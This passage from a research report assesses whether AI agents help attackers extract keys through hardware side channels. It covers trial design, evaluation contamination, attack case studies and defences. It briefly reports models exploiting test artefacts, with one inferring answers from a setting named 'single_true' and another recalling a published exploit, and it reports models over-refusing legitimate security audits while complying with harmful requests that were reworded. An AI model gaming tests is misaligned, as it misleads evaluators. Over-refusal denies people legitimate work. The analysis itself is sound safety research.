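where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the agent, and p̄ is their average. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

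For a rise from 10% to 40%, p̄ is 0.25. The first term in the bracket is 1.96 · √0.375 = 1.20 and the second is 0.84 · √0.33 = 0.48. Their sum is 1.68, and its square, about 2.83, divided by 0.3² gives 31.5, so the trial needs about 32 people per group. This formula is an approximation. An exact test is safer with such small groups and needs about 38 people per group.

| Success with internet only | Success with agent | People per group |
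|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 70% | 90% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 1% | 4% | 424 |

A trial with 32 people per group can detect only a large effect, and it can easily miss even that if the task is harder than expected. Suppose only 2% of novices succeed without the agent, and the agent multiplies their odds of success by six, as in the first row. Their success rate then rises to about 11%. Detecting this increase would take about 120 people per group, and a trial with 32 per group would miss it more than two-thirds of the time. A small pilot can reveal that the task is too hard before the organizers recruit everyone else.

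Testing novices and practitioners separately doubles the total number of participants from 64 to 128. Analyzing protected and unprotected targets separately as well results in four comparisons. With a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% if the comparisons were independent. The organizers can name one comparison in advance as the main result, or use a stricter threshold of 1.25% for each, which raises the requirement in the first row to about 46 people per group.

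The trial would be large but feasible. If 128 people spent 40 hours on each of two targets, it would take 10,240 hours. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours. Recruiting 64 practitioners would probably be harder than paying for the time, since the reverse-engineering study with novices and experts included only 24 experts.

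### Contamination, elicitation and publication bias

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test or its answers. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench in which Astra failed to exploit the V8 flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain control of the program. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated Astra's perfect score on the benchmark, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

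In a side-channel trial, an agent could help a criminal attack a popular chip by recalling a paper that explains where the chip leaks. Researchers would be wrong to count this recall only if they then claimed that the agent can attack chips nobody has studied. A trial could include both studied and unstudied devices and report their results separately. For the studied devices, the group with internet access but no agent could find the same paper, so the uplift would be the time and effort the agent saves in finding and understanding it.

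The test setup can also reveal answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one did from a setting whose name contained "single_true". A trace file named after its key would similarly reveal the answer in a blind attack, so someone outside the team should search the agent's files for such clues before the trial begins.

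Weak elicitation, where the test fails to bring out what the model can do, has the opposite effect. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with model access never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone may not solve the problem. In a side-channel trial, the organizers could first develop the agent's instructions and tools on other devices, then let participants practice with them. The internet group would need the same amount of practice with ordinary software.

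Publication bias arises when researchers publish successes more often than failures. Suppose that an agent raises the true success rate from 10% to 20%, and that many teams test it with 32 people per group. If three people in a team's internet group succeed, ten in the agent group must succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That team would report a rise of 22 percentage points, more than twice the real effect. If teams published only significant results, readers would greatly overestimate how much the agent helps.

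Registering a trial before it starts makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. Hong and colleagues registered theirs and published the null result. Studies of agents without a control group could also register their target devices in advance and then report every one, including those the agent failed to break. Published results can also understate how often attacks succeed, because a company may withhold a successful attack until the manufacturer has fixed the product, and a criminal has no reason to publish.

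## Which attackers gain, and what defenders can do

An agent helps most when an attacker lacks knowledge or has little time for analysis. It helps less when the hard part is getting hold of the device, connecting to it or recording enough traces. The main obstacle depends on who is attacking and what the key protects.

### A hobbyist with one unprotected microcontroller

A hobbyist who owns the device can open it, reprogram it and break it without consequences. A suitable training board is cheap, so the main obstacle is learning electronics, statistics and cryptography. An agent could greatly reduce how much the hobbyist has to learn by writing the analysis code, identifying the cipher library and explaining errors. Waligóra's claim about non-experts fits this case best, although he prepared the toolkit himself. If the target isn't a training board, the hobbyist still has to connect the probe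 and find a trigger.

A hobbyist who extracts a key from their own device usually harms nobody, because the key protects only that device. The attack becomes dangerous if the manufacturer put the same key in every device.

### A criminal group and a shared key

Philips used one AES key to protect firmware updates for every Hue smart lamp of a given type. In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn, Shamir and Weingarten (2017) extracted that key with power analysis, which let them write firmware that the lamps would accept as genuine. They also found a flaw in the lamps' radio protocol that let them take over lamps from a distance. Together, the key and the flaw made possible a worm that spreads from lamp to lamp. They estimated that about 15,000 randomly placed lamps would be enough for the worm to spread throughout a city the size of Paris. Philips fixed the radio flaw after the researchers reported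 it.

The equipment cost only a few hundred dollars, but the team was exceptionally skilled. Shamir co-invented RSA, and O'Flynn created the ChipWhisperer. They had to develop a new version of the attack, and they found the key without seeing a genuine update. Expertise was therefore a much bigger barrier than equipment, and agents could help most in such cases. Agents could probably also help with the radio protocol and the firmware, since both are software problems.

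A simple calculation shows which products this would put at risk. If finding the key costs F, each device is worth v to the criminals and reaching each device costs c, the attack pays when the number of devices N exceeds

N = F / (v − c)

Suppose that expert labor costs €40,000, equipment costs €10,000, v is €6 and c is €1. The attack is then profitable if the product line has more than 10,000 devices. If an agent cuts the labor cost to €10,000, the threshold falls to 4,000. The agent therefore changes the decision only for product lines of between 4,000 and 10,000 devices, and a product that has sold a million units was already worth attacking.

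### A laboratory and a certified chip

Separate keys don't help if one key is valuable enough by itself. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, described an attack on Infineon's security chips. The time the chips took for one step of an elliptic-curve signature depended on a secret one-time number, and electromagnetic measurements revealed the differences in timing. Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. Someone who extracts its key can make a working copy of the device.

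The recording takes only a few minutes, but the attacker has to get hold of the YubiKey, open it and return it before the owner becomes suspicious. Many accounts also require a password. The equipment cost roughly €10,000, near the limit of what ENISA calls "standard". The skill was much rarer, since the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Roche had no source code and first studied the library on a programmable smart card that also used it. Yubico has replaced the library in newer devices, but owners cannot update the older ones.

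For a laboratory with this kind of expertise, an agent would add speed more than new abilities. It could turn papers into programs and try many filters overnight, as Gagnerot's did, but it couldn't shorten the measurements. For *Primitive-Level vs. Implementation-Level DPA Security*, Momin, Standaert and Verhamme (2025) spent a month measuring the protected AES circuit in a certified STM32U5 microcontroller. They found a flaw in what appeared to be its masking, but only with tens of millions of measurements. At the speed of Waligóra's equipment, 30 million measurements would take about 17 days.

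### Attacks without a probe, and criminal use

Some power attacks require no lab equipment. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes attacks on reconfigurable chips that several customers share, in which one customer builds a power monitor out of the chip's own logic and records traces of another customer's computation. An agent with an account on such a service could take every measurement itself, so the need for physical work, which protects most products, would not stop it. Defenders can add sensors that detect the monitoring or circuits that even out the power draw an attacker sees.

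An attacker who works on a chip's design could add a leak instead of looking for one. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* describes a competition in which people with little hardware expertise used language models to insert malicious changes, including side-channel leaks, into designs.

None of the studies discussed so far reports a criminal using an agent for a physical side-channel attack. This is weak evidence that no such crime has occurred, because the studies are mostly research experiments and none looked for crimes. A proper search would cover court records, manufacturers' incident reports and AI companies' reports of misuse. Even that could miss cases, because a copied key produces valid signatures and a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

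### Making each key less useful

If every lamp had had its own key, extracting one key would not have given an attacker control of the other lamps. With separate keys, the criminals in the earlier calculation would have to measure every device. If that cost €200 for a device worth €6, they would lose money even if an agent made the method cheaper to find. The manufacturer would have to generate, load and keep track of a key for each device, and could no longer encrypt one update for all of them. It could instead prevent forgery by signing its updates. The device then needs only a public key to check the signature, and nobody can use that key to sign a malicious update.

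Limiting how often a device uses a key makes it harder for an attacker to collect traces. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) concludes that short key lifetimes would make its attack impractical. Whether a given limit is low enough depends on the leak. By the standard estimate, 1,000 traces are enough for an attack if the correlation is about 0.17 or higher. A limit of 1,000 uses would not stop an attack on the unprotected mbedTLS code that Waligóra measured, which needs an estimated 86 traces, but it could stop an attack on a masked version that needs 3,000. A low limit can also lock out legitimate users, and it does little against attacks that need only a few traces.

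Re-keying replaces the key automatically. In the scheme that Momin and colleagues studied, the device doesn't encrypt an arbitrary message with its main key. Two bits of the input select one of four fixed messages, and the device encrypts that message to produce the next key. It repeats this with the next two bits until it has used all 128. An attacker can then see each key encrypt only four different messages. Using more bits at each stage makes the scheme faster but gives the attacker more messages to compare:

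| Input bits per stage | Different messages per key | AES encryptions per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 |

The attacker can still record the same four messages many times and average away the noise, so the scheme works only if four noise-free measurements reveal little. They reveal too much on a chip that handles one byte at a time. The Hamming weight of a random byte carries about 2.5 bits of information, so four weights carry about 10 bits, and a key byte has only 8 bits. If the chip handles all 16 bytes at once and the attacker sees only their total Hamming weight, each measurement carries about 4.5 bits, so four give at most 18 bits about a 128-bit key. Real chips can leak more than the total, so Momin and colleagues tested one.

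They used the unprotected AES circuit of an STM32F4 microcontroller, which handles 128 bits at once and takes 11 clock cycles per encryption, so the 64 encryptions take at least 704 cycles. Even so, the balance of speed and security was similar to that of the protected STM32U5 circuit, or slightly better. They see the lack of a standard for this kind of re-keying as the main practical obstacle, because both ends of a connection would have to agree on a special design.

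### Weakening the signal and detecting the attacker

Masking forces the attacker to combine several measurements, and each additional random share makes this harder. According to the survey of power attacks, d + 1 shares should in theory resist attacks that combine up to d moments. In the simple one-bit model with a correlation of 0.1 at each moment, the standard estimate of the traces needed rises from 277,000 with two shares to about 28 million with three and 2.8 billion with four. At a twentieth of a second per trace, recording 2.8 billion would take more than four years. An agent can't reduce the number of traces needed unless it finds a flaw in the masking.

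Each share also takes up space on the chip. In the study of ML-KEM verification, going from four shares to six increased the use of each of the three listed hardware resources by about 30%. The study also found that highly parallel hardware can create new leaks that weaken the protection. The STM32U5 also shows that masking in a finished product may protect less than its design suggests.

Constant-time code stops timing attacks and would have prevented EUCLEAK, but it can slow programs and doesn't protect against power analysis. A defender's agent may have an advantage over an attacker's in finding timing flaws, because the manufacturer can give it the source code and the compiled library. Roche had to infer how Infineon's library worked from measurements. But many expert evaluations had missed the same flaw, so having more information doesn't guarantee finding it.

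Tamper detection makes physical access harder. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new product line with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the chip. The chip won't start if someone removes the layer. Today, customers who need this protection often build it from special enclosures and other parts, which is expensive. Samples of AMD's version are due in the second half of 2027.

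AMD says the protection covers only specified physical attacks and that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". The sensors are meant to stop people from observing the transistors through the back of the chip or disturbing them with a laser. An attacker who measures current on the circuit board might not trigger them. Tamper detection that reacted to someone opening the case would make an attack like EUCLEAK harder, but a small login device has little room or power for it.

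### Language models that help designers

Designers can also use language models to look for leaks before they make a chip, when changes are still cheap. NetlistWhisperer, which Roy, Nair and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, examines a netlist, the list of a circuit's gates and the wires between them. According to *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, several fine-tuned GPT models predict how each wire would score in a leakage test and vote on the result. The system then writes a masked version of the circuit.

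Voting is meant to help because leaking wires are rare. If 100 wires in a circuit of 10,000 leak, a program that labels every wire safe is 99% accurate but useless. The review reports that NetlistWhisperer classifies vulnerabilities accurately but gives no error rates and no measurements from a finished chip. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024) also describes NetlistWhisperer as a tool for use before manufacture. The tool's predictions could save designers many slow power simulations, but they don't establish that the masked circuit is secure.

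*SCAR* (2023) reports error rates for a related method, which uses a neural network that takes the design as input in the form of a graph. On designs not used in training, the network found up to 91.8% of the leaking parts, and even at best it missed about one in 12. An attacker may need only one leak, so a designer can't assume a design is secure because the network finds no leaks.

In *LLM4PQC*, Perera, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn C code for quantum-resistant cryptography into circuits. They tried each of five routines ten times, counting an attempt as successful if the code compiled, gave the correct output in simulation and met its speed target. Three routines succeeded every time, one succeeded seven times, and the hardest, a random-number sampler for the signature scheme Falcon, succeeded four times. They then synthesized the successful designs and measured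 their size, but did not test them for leakage or measure power traces.

The review says the workflow's prompts enforce constant-time execution, but the two prompts that Perera and colleagues print don't mention it, and their results include no test of it. The sampler repeats its work until it finds an acceptable value, so its running time varies. This variation is harmless only if the number of repetitions doesn't depend on the key. The review also mentions LLM4SecurePQC, a later extension meant to resist side-channel attacks, but gives no test results for it. The review's three authors all worked on NetlistWhisperer, LLM4PQC and the extension.

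*Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) evaluates performance, chip area and power consumption. A circuit that uses little power on average can still reveal its key through small variations in power use.

In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit for ML-KEM and ML-DSA on a physical chip. Claude Code did most of the work on the circuit over six months, while a developer reviewed everything it produced. The finished circuit gave correct results in 779,945 checks. It also encrypts its stored keys with a key tied to the individual chip. But Park and colleagues didn't test for leakage, and they explicitly don't claim that the circuit resists side-channel attacks.

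Their experience shows a weakness in the tests LLM4PQC relied on. An earlier version of their circuit passed every known-answer test even though it sometimes skipped the last part of a check on its signatures. Randomized tests found the error, which appeared only when the circuit had to repeat the signing procedure five times. The fixed tests never made it do that. A similar error in LLM4PQC's Falcon sampler could pass 1,000 fixed tests.

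Claude's success rate also fell as the work moved closer to the hardware, from 85% of 53 documentation tasks to 50% of 14 tasks that involved getting the physical system to work. Park and colleagues attribute this drop to the model needing information that wasn't in any file. The tasks also differed in other ways, and 14 is a small sample, but an attacker's agent would face the same difficulty with a loose probe or a badly timed trigger.

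### Restricting access to models

AI companies could refuse requests for help with side-channel attacks, or answer them only for verified users. These restrictions would work best against attackers who depend on models that run only on the companies' servers. But Zhou and colleagues ran SCA-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5, all from model families that people can download, and nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. The largest versions need expensive servers, which a criminal group could rent, though the expense would deter some hobbyists.

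SCA-GPT's high success rates are for test verdicts, not recovered keys, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the researchers ran the models on their own machines. The result therefore doesn't show that a downloadable model can carry out a blind attack, but it suggests that restricting closed models would not prevent people from automating much of the analysis. A restriction would delay attackers more if closed models were much better at the remaining steps, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

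Refusals can also block legitimate work. The review of secure hardware design describes HarmChip, a test that covers 120 threats in 16 areas of hardware security. Leading models refused legitimate requests, such as security audits, that contained words like "Trojan", but complied with harmful requests phrased as ordinary engineering work. All three of the review's authors helped develop HarmChip. The review gives no refusal rates, so it is unclear how often models make these mistakes with side-channel questions.

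Testing laboratories have to carry out the same attacks as criminals to find out whether a product resists them. AI companies could give verified laboratories fuller access, and certification bodies already know which ones they have approved. Many laboratories also handle confidential designs that they may not be allowed to send to an outside company, so a model they can run on their own computers suits them better. Restricting downloadable models would therefore take away a useful tool for defense. Independent researchers would also need a way to qualify for fuller access, because a list of approved laboratories could exclude people like the team that warned Philips about its lamps.
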